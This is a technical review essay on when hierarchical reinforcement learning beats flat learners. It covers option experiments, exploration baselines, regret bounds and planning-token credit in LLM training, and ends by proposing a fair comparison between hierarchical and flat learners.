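A hierarchy is worth the effort of finding it only if no simpler change to a flat learner would do as well. When the agent observes the full state, a flat policy can already be optimal, so a hierarchy can offer only faster learning. Sceptics argue that flat learners can get most of that speed with simpler methods. Without a high-level policy, an agent can still stick with one way of behaving for a while when it explores, and it can carry rewards back over several steps at once.

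### Correct options that slow learning

Jong and colleagues found no added benefit from doorway options in their replay experiment, and they also showed that perfect options can make exploration worse. Their four-room grid had 104 cells. Each episode began in the upper-left room, and the only reward was 1 for reaching a goal in the lower-right room, at least five steps from any doorway. One agent had the usual four moves plus four options, available from the start, that led to the doorways by the best route from anywhere in the grid. It did worse than plain Q-learning, averaged over 50 runs.

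Until the agent finds the goal, it chooses at random, and every option it picks takes it back to a doorway. About half of its available choices are options, so it makes five moves in a row without picking one only about once in 30 tries, and those five moves also have to lead to the goal. The agent overtook plain Q-learning when it received the options only after 20 episodes, and also when it could not use them in the goal's room. But delaying the options does not help the agent find the goal for the first time, and barring them from the goal's room requires knowing which room that is.

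When agents explored more systematically, options neither hurt nor helped. Jong and colleagues set the initial Q-values higher than any achievable return, so that each choice lost value when the agent tried it and the untried ones looked better. These agents learned equally fast with and without options, even when one option led straight to the goal from every cell. Such an agent has to try each inferior action until it learns that the action is inferior, and adding options doesn't reduce the number of these trials.

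Options helped much more when they replaced single moves than when they were added to them. An agent that had only options outside the goal's room and only single moves inside it learned very quickly. It could end up in only four places after an option and 24 after a move. The agent learned faster because it had fewer choices to consider, but the designer had to know where it would need single moves.

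### Separating exploration from training

By 2019, hierarchies such as HIRO could solve robot tasks on which flat learners made almost no progress. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested four explanations for this advantage. A high-level action lasts longer than a primitive action, and it specifies a position to walk to instead of forces at the robot's joints. Each of these two differences could help the agent either to learn from its experience or to collect better experience, which gives the four explanations.

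| | Help with training | Help with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Choices last several steps | Rewards travel back in fewer updates | The robot keeps going long enough to reach new places |
| Choices are meaningful | Values are easier to learn for positions than for joint forces | Trying random positions covers more ground than trying random forces |

The experiments used four tasks with the simulated ant: Ant Maze, Ant Push, and two in which the ant pushes a small block to a target, one of them in a maze. HIRO's goals were changes in the ant's horizontal position. All agents trained for ten million steps, with five runs each.

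HIRO's manager normally sets a goal every ten steps and learns from records that each cover ten steps. Nachum and colleagues varied these two numbers separately. Learning from one-step records badly hurt performance in Ant Maze and Ant Push, but beyond one step, longer records were not consistently better. Keeping each goal for longer while collecting experience made no difference in Ant Maze and tended to help in the other three tasks. Even with a new goal at every step, HIRO often made progress where flat learners made none, so keeping goals for several steps did not explain the whole gap.

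They then tested whether a flat learner could succeed with HIRO's experience by training one alongside HIRO, with 30 per cent of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70 per cent from its own. It did about as well as HIRO in three tasks and slightly worse in Ant Maze, provided that it learned from the rewards of several steps at once. Three steps worked best. A flat learner with multi-step rewards but without HIRO's experience still made almost no progress. The flat learner therefore lacked good experience, and choosing among positions instead of joint forces did little to make training easier.

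Finally, Nachum and colleagues gave flat learners two ways to collect such experience for themselves:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one policy on the task reward and another to reach randomly chosen positions. Every few steps the agent picks which policy to follow, choosing the explorer 20 per cent of the time.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five policies on the task reward and picks one of them at random every few steps.

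Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each came close to HIRO in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short in the block maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short in Ant Push. Keeping the same policy for several steps was almost always better than choosing again at every step. Nachum and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies succeeded on these tasks mainly because of exploration.

The two flat methods have no high-level policy, but they still commit to a behaviour for several steps, which is a simple form of temporal abstraction. Explore & Exploit also relies on the same hand-picked goal space as HIRO. The experiments therefore show that a learned manager was unnecessary, but leave open whether the other parts of a hierarchy were needed. Explore & Exploit avoids the conflict between local and task rewards because the policy that solves the task learns from the task reward alone.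 Its explorer learns from a local reward, but only helps to collect experience.

Nachum and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to other kinds of hierarchy, sparser rewards or skills that an agent reuses across tasks. Three-step rewards were enough for the ant, but would do little for an agent whose only reward comes after thousands of decisions. Other experiments have found that hierarchy also helps with credit assignment. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a hierarchical method outperformed flat learners across a range of tasks even without an advantage in exploration, generalization or transfer. The tests of eigenoptions and of Google's internal reinforcement learning also pointed to easier credit assignment.

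### When a hierarchy provably saves experience

Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, worked out when options reduce an upper bound on regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns. Their algorithm keeps a set of models that fit its experience and acts on the most favourable one. The options replace the primitive actions. Fruit and Lazaric assume that the options allow the best possible average reward, that there are no more options than primitive actions, and that each option's duration has a limit. In the long run, the bound is then no higher with options than without if

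D_O √S + T_max ≤ D √(S τ_min)

S is the number of states. D is the diameter, the expected time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. D_O is the diameter for an agent that can use only options. T_max is the longest any option can last, and τ_min is the shortest average duration of any option. The options should last long on average without making any state much harder to reach. Options that average four steps halve the bound if they leave the diameter unchanged and T_max is small compared with D√S.

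Fruit and Lazaric illustrate this with a d-by-d grid, where each option moves up to m cells in one direction and is equally likely to stop after any number of steps from 1 to m. In a large grid, the bound with options divided by the bound without them is about

(1 + (m² + m) / (2d − 2)) × √(2 / (m + 1))

With d = 100, this is 0.64 for m = 7 but 1.45 for m = 30, so options that are too long do more harm than good. The actual regret in the simulations followed the same pattern. If every option moves exactly m cells, the inequality never holds, because it can then be very hard for the agent to reach the next cell.

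A smaller upper bound does not prove lower regret, though Fruit and Lazaric point out that neither bound could be much lower in the worst case. The result also depends on the limit on option durations. If an option can return to a state before it ends, their bound with options eventually becomes larger than the one without, and they don't know whether this is a weakness of options or of the proof.

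Jong and colleagues found no benefit from options under optimistic exploration. Fruit and Lazaric's algorithm is also optimistic but does benefit, probably because it replaces the agent's moves with options, while Jong and colleagues added options to the moves. Replacing the moves saves the agent many trials, as long as the options still let it go everywhere it needs to.

### Repeated parts and exits

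A hierarchy can also reduce the experience an agent needs when the same subproblem occurs in many places. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) divides an MDP's states into parts, such as the rooms of a building. Two parts are equivalent if their states match one to one, with the same rewards and transition probabilities. Let M be the number of states in the largest part, including its exits, and K the number of different kinds of part. A standard regret bound for a flat learner is proportional to the total number of states. The paper's bound replaces that number with M√K.

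Suppose a building has 100 rooms of four kinds, each with 25 cells and two exits. The flat bound is proportional to 2,500, and the new one to 27 × √4 = 54. The agent needs less experience because what it learns in one room applies to every room of that kind. It must know in advance how to divide the building and which rooms are alike. But it doesn't need a hierarchical policy, because the bound also holds when it plans with a flat method. A sceptic can therefore attribute the saving to knowledge about the building, which a flat learner can use too.

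The hierarchy itself helps with computation. In Wen and colleagues' method, the planner solves each kind of room for several sets of exit values, turns each solution into an option, and then plans over the exits alone. If the collection always includes a set within ε of the true exit values, the best option for a room loses at most 2ε, the same kind of bound that applies to imperfect local rewards. However, the number of sets grows quickly with the number of exits. With exit values between 0 and 100 and ε = 5, a room with two exits needs up to 20² = 400 sets, and a room with four exits needs up to 160,000. If every policy leaves a room by a predictable exit, one option per exit is enough for an optimal plan.

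*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about repetition for deterministic tasks with sparse rewards. It shows that skills help less when solutions are harder to compress, or shorten by reusing a few common sequences of actions.

### HBPI-UCRL: learning both levels at once

*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound for an agent that learns its subtask policies and its high-level policy together, a case the 2017 and 2020 bounds do not cover. The paper's algorithm, HBPI-UCRL, plays episodes until it can guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that its policy is within ε of the recursively optimal one. As in MAXQ, a recursively optimal policy can be worse than the best flat policy.

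Because the subtask policies are still changing, Jonsson and colleagues need a guarantee that a subtask policy that is nearly optimal by its local reward also has nearly the right effect on the task. They impose two conditions, which must hold for every subtask policy and every starting state:

distance between final states ≤ 2 × loss of local reward

difference in task reward ≤ loss of local reward

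Both compare the policy with an optimal policy for the same subtask. The distance is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities of ending there. It is 0 if they always end in the same state and 2 if they never do.

A subtask with two good exits can easily break the condition on final states. Suppose one exit earns a local reward of 1 and the other earns 0.99. A policy that uses the second exit loses only 0.01, so the condition allows a distance of 0.02, but the actual distance is 2. Uncertain success can also break the condition. If the best policy reaches its target 60 per cent of the time, a policy that reaches it 50 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up elsewhere loses 0.1. The condition then allows a distance of 0.2, but the actual distance can be 1.

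The condition on task reward fails if the local reward leaves out something that matters to the task. Jonsson and colleagues give an example in which an agent walks through four rooms and collects treasures on its way to a goal. Each subtask's local reward counts the treasures as well as reaching the correct exit. They prove that both conditions hold if the agent has enough time to collect everything in a room. If the local reward counted only the exit, a policy that left the treasures behind would lose task reward without losing any local reward.

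The table shows how the number of episodes that is enough to guarantee a good policy grows for HBPI-UCRL and its flat counterpart, BPI-UCRL, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. N is the number of high-level states, such as rooms, S is the number of states within a subtask, and A is the number of actions. Each episode has H high-level choices, each lasting h steps.

| | Sparse rewards | Any rewards |
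|---|---|---|
| HBPI-UCRL | S A H² h² / ε² | S A H⁴ h⁶ / ε² |
| BPI-UCRL | N S A H² h² / ε² | N S A H⁴ h⁴ / ε² |

If rewards are sparse, meaning that they add up to at most 1 in an episode of the task and in each subtask, the hierarchical bound is N times smaller, or 100 times smaller for a building with 100 rooms. With other rewards, it is smaller only if N is greater than h², so subtasks of ten steps would need more than 100 rooms. Jonsson and colleagues derived these expressions for cases that require very high confidence in the algorithm's answer.

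They also ran both algorithms on mazes of three-by-three rooms with sparse rewards. As the number of rooms grew, the number of episodes HBPI-UCRL needed before it could stop grew only in proportion to √N. BPI-UCRL's grew much faster, and BPI-UCRL was too slow to run on mazes larger than ten by ten rooms. In the smallest mazes, BPI-UCRL could stop sooner, although HBPI-UCRL had already found a good policy in fewer episodes.

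HBPI-UCRL's advantage comes from combining experience from all rooms, which it can do because it is given in advance the fact that all subtasks share the same dynamics. BPI-UCRL learns about every cell of every room separately. A flat learner that also combined this experience might remove much of this advantage, but the main comparison does not include one. The conditions are also narrow, since in every example Jonsson and colleagues know of, the best policy for a subtask always ends in the same state. They ask whether hierarchical learning might be efficient only for subtasks of this kind.

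### Planning and execution in flat language models

Developers usually train language models as flat policies. Such a policy can be optimal because its state contains the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that most methods assign credit directly from the final result, and that methods that update one estimate from another, as hierarchies do with exit values, remain largely unexplored for language models.

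A flat policy might still develop its own division between planning and execution. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this division in eight models that they trained mostly on mathematics problems. They collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as a planning token and all other tokens, including calculations, as execution tokens.

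Early in training, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens. Later, their planning phrases became more varied, and their answers became longer and more accurate. In stronger models the early phase was short or absent, presumably because they could already calculate reliably. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers and found that planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors.

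The researchers call this an emergent hierarchy, but it is weaker than the hierarchies in the options framework. The model doesn't choose a plan that stays in force for several steps, and the researchers use their own rule to decide which tokens count as planning. The measurements show that ordinary training on a task reward can affect planning and calculation at different times, without separate levels or local rewards. Because variety, length and accuracy all rose together, it remains unclear whether more varied planning caused the rise in accuracy.

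### HICRA: more credit for planning tokens

Wang and colleagues used this division to modify GRPO, a flat method that has the model write several answers to each question. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage A, which is the answer's reward minus the average for the group. Their method, HICRA, changes the advantage of planning tokens to

A′ = A + 0.2 |A|

and leaves the others alone. In a good answer with an advantage of 0.5, planning tokens get 0.6. In a bad answer with an advantage of −0.5, they get −0.4. Planning therefore earns extra credit when the answer is right and less blame when it is wrong.

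The extra term is never negative, so HICRA adds credit as well as redistributing it. A planning phrase that appears equally often in answers with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 has an average advantage of 0 under GRPO but 0.1 under HICRA. In effect, the model receives a small local reward for writing planning phrases whether or not they help.

The table shows scores in per cent on four sets of mathematics problems, first for GRPO and then for HICRA.

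| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 → 73.1 | 60.0 → 65.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 72.7 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 → 31.0 | 23.8 → 27.6 | 38.9 → 42.5 | 45.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3 → 18.8 | 11.4 → 14.8 | 36.8 → 38.6 | 41.9 → 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 27.2 → 25.8 | 20.3 → 21.2 |

HICRA usually did better than GRPO with the Qwen models, but the results with Llama were mixed. Its lead over flat methods in general is less clear. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, ORZ, another flat method, had the same scores as HICRA on four of the six problem sets, a higher score on Minerva and a lower one on the remaining set.

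Wang and colleagues attribute HICRA's gains to exploration, because it kept the model's planning phrases more varied than GRPO did. Encouraging variety in all tokens made Qwen2.5-7B-Base's answers longer without consistently improving accuracy. On one set of 500 problems, this approach scored 57.4 per cent, compared with 77.6 for GRPO and 80.2 for HICRA. As with the ant, the benefit came from exploring among meaningful choices, which a flat policy could do without a manager.

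### What laboratories disclose

Moonshot AI has published more than most about how it trains a model to direct others. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.5's trained orchestrator can create up to 100 sub-agents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. Its successor, K2.6, raises these limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, but Zhang treats the larger numbers as describing how the product runs, not as evidence about training. Moonshot has not published the full training algorithm, so other researchers can't easily reproduce the results.

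*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a July 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 models with reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning leading to successful answers, but disclosed little else about its training methods. One of the models has an "ultra" mode in which it creates several sub-agents and gives each a piece of the task. The article does not explain how the model learned to divide up tasks, or what reward, if any, the sub-agents received in training, so it is unclear whether this hierarchy came from hierarchical training.

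The orchestrator in *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) learned to create more sub-agents as tasks became more complex and to arrange them to match each task's structure, but the resulting system did not necessarily outperform a single agent.

### The comparison that would decide the matter

To test whether a hierarchy helps beyond exploration, researchers would have to give a hierarchical and a flat learner equal computing power, equal prior knowledge and an equally strong exploration method. The hierarchical learner's total has to include the computation used to discover the hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues stress that the benefits may outweigh this computation only over time, so a fair test would also cover a series of related tasks.

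Equal knowledge means that the flat learner can use whatever the designer built into the hierarchy. If the hierarchy is designed on the assumption that all rooms work alike, the flat learner should combine its experience across rooms too. If the hierarchy uses positions as goals, the flat learner should have an explorer that reaches positions, as in Explore & Exploit. Both should start from the same pretrained network and learn from rewards over several steps. Training both on the same recorded experience would remove any remaining difference in exploration, so any advantage of the hierarchy would have to come from how it learns.

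Existing experiments meet only some of these requirements. Nachum and colleagues matched the goal space and largely matched exploration, but tested one task at a time. HiPER's flat baselines lacked its penalty for keeping a subgoal, and the flat baseline for internal reinforcement learning lacked the metacontroller's extra training.

The same experiment could also test the choice of reward by training the low level once on the task reward and once on a local reward, with everything else kept the same. If the local reward helped only when each agent collected its own experience, it would be helping through exploration, and a separate explorer could do the same without affecting the policy that solves the task. If it still helped when the agents learned from identical experience, it would also be making credit assignment easier, and adding a better explorer to a flat learner would not replace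 it.
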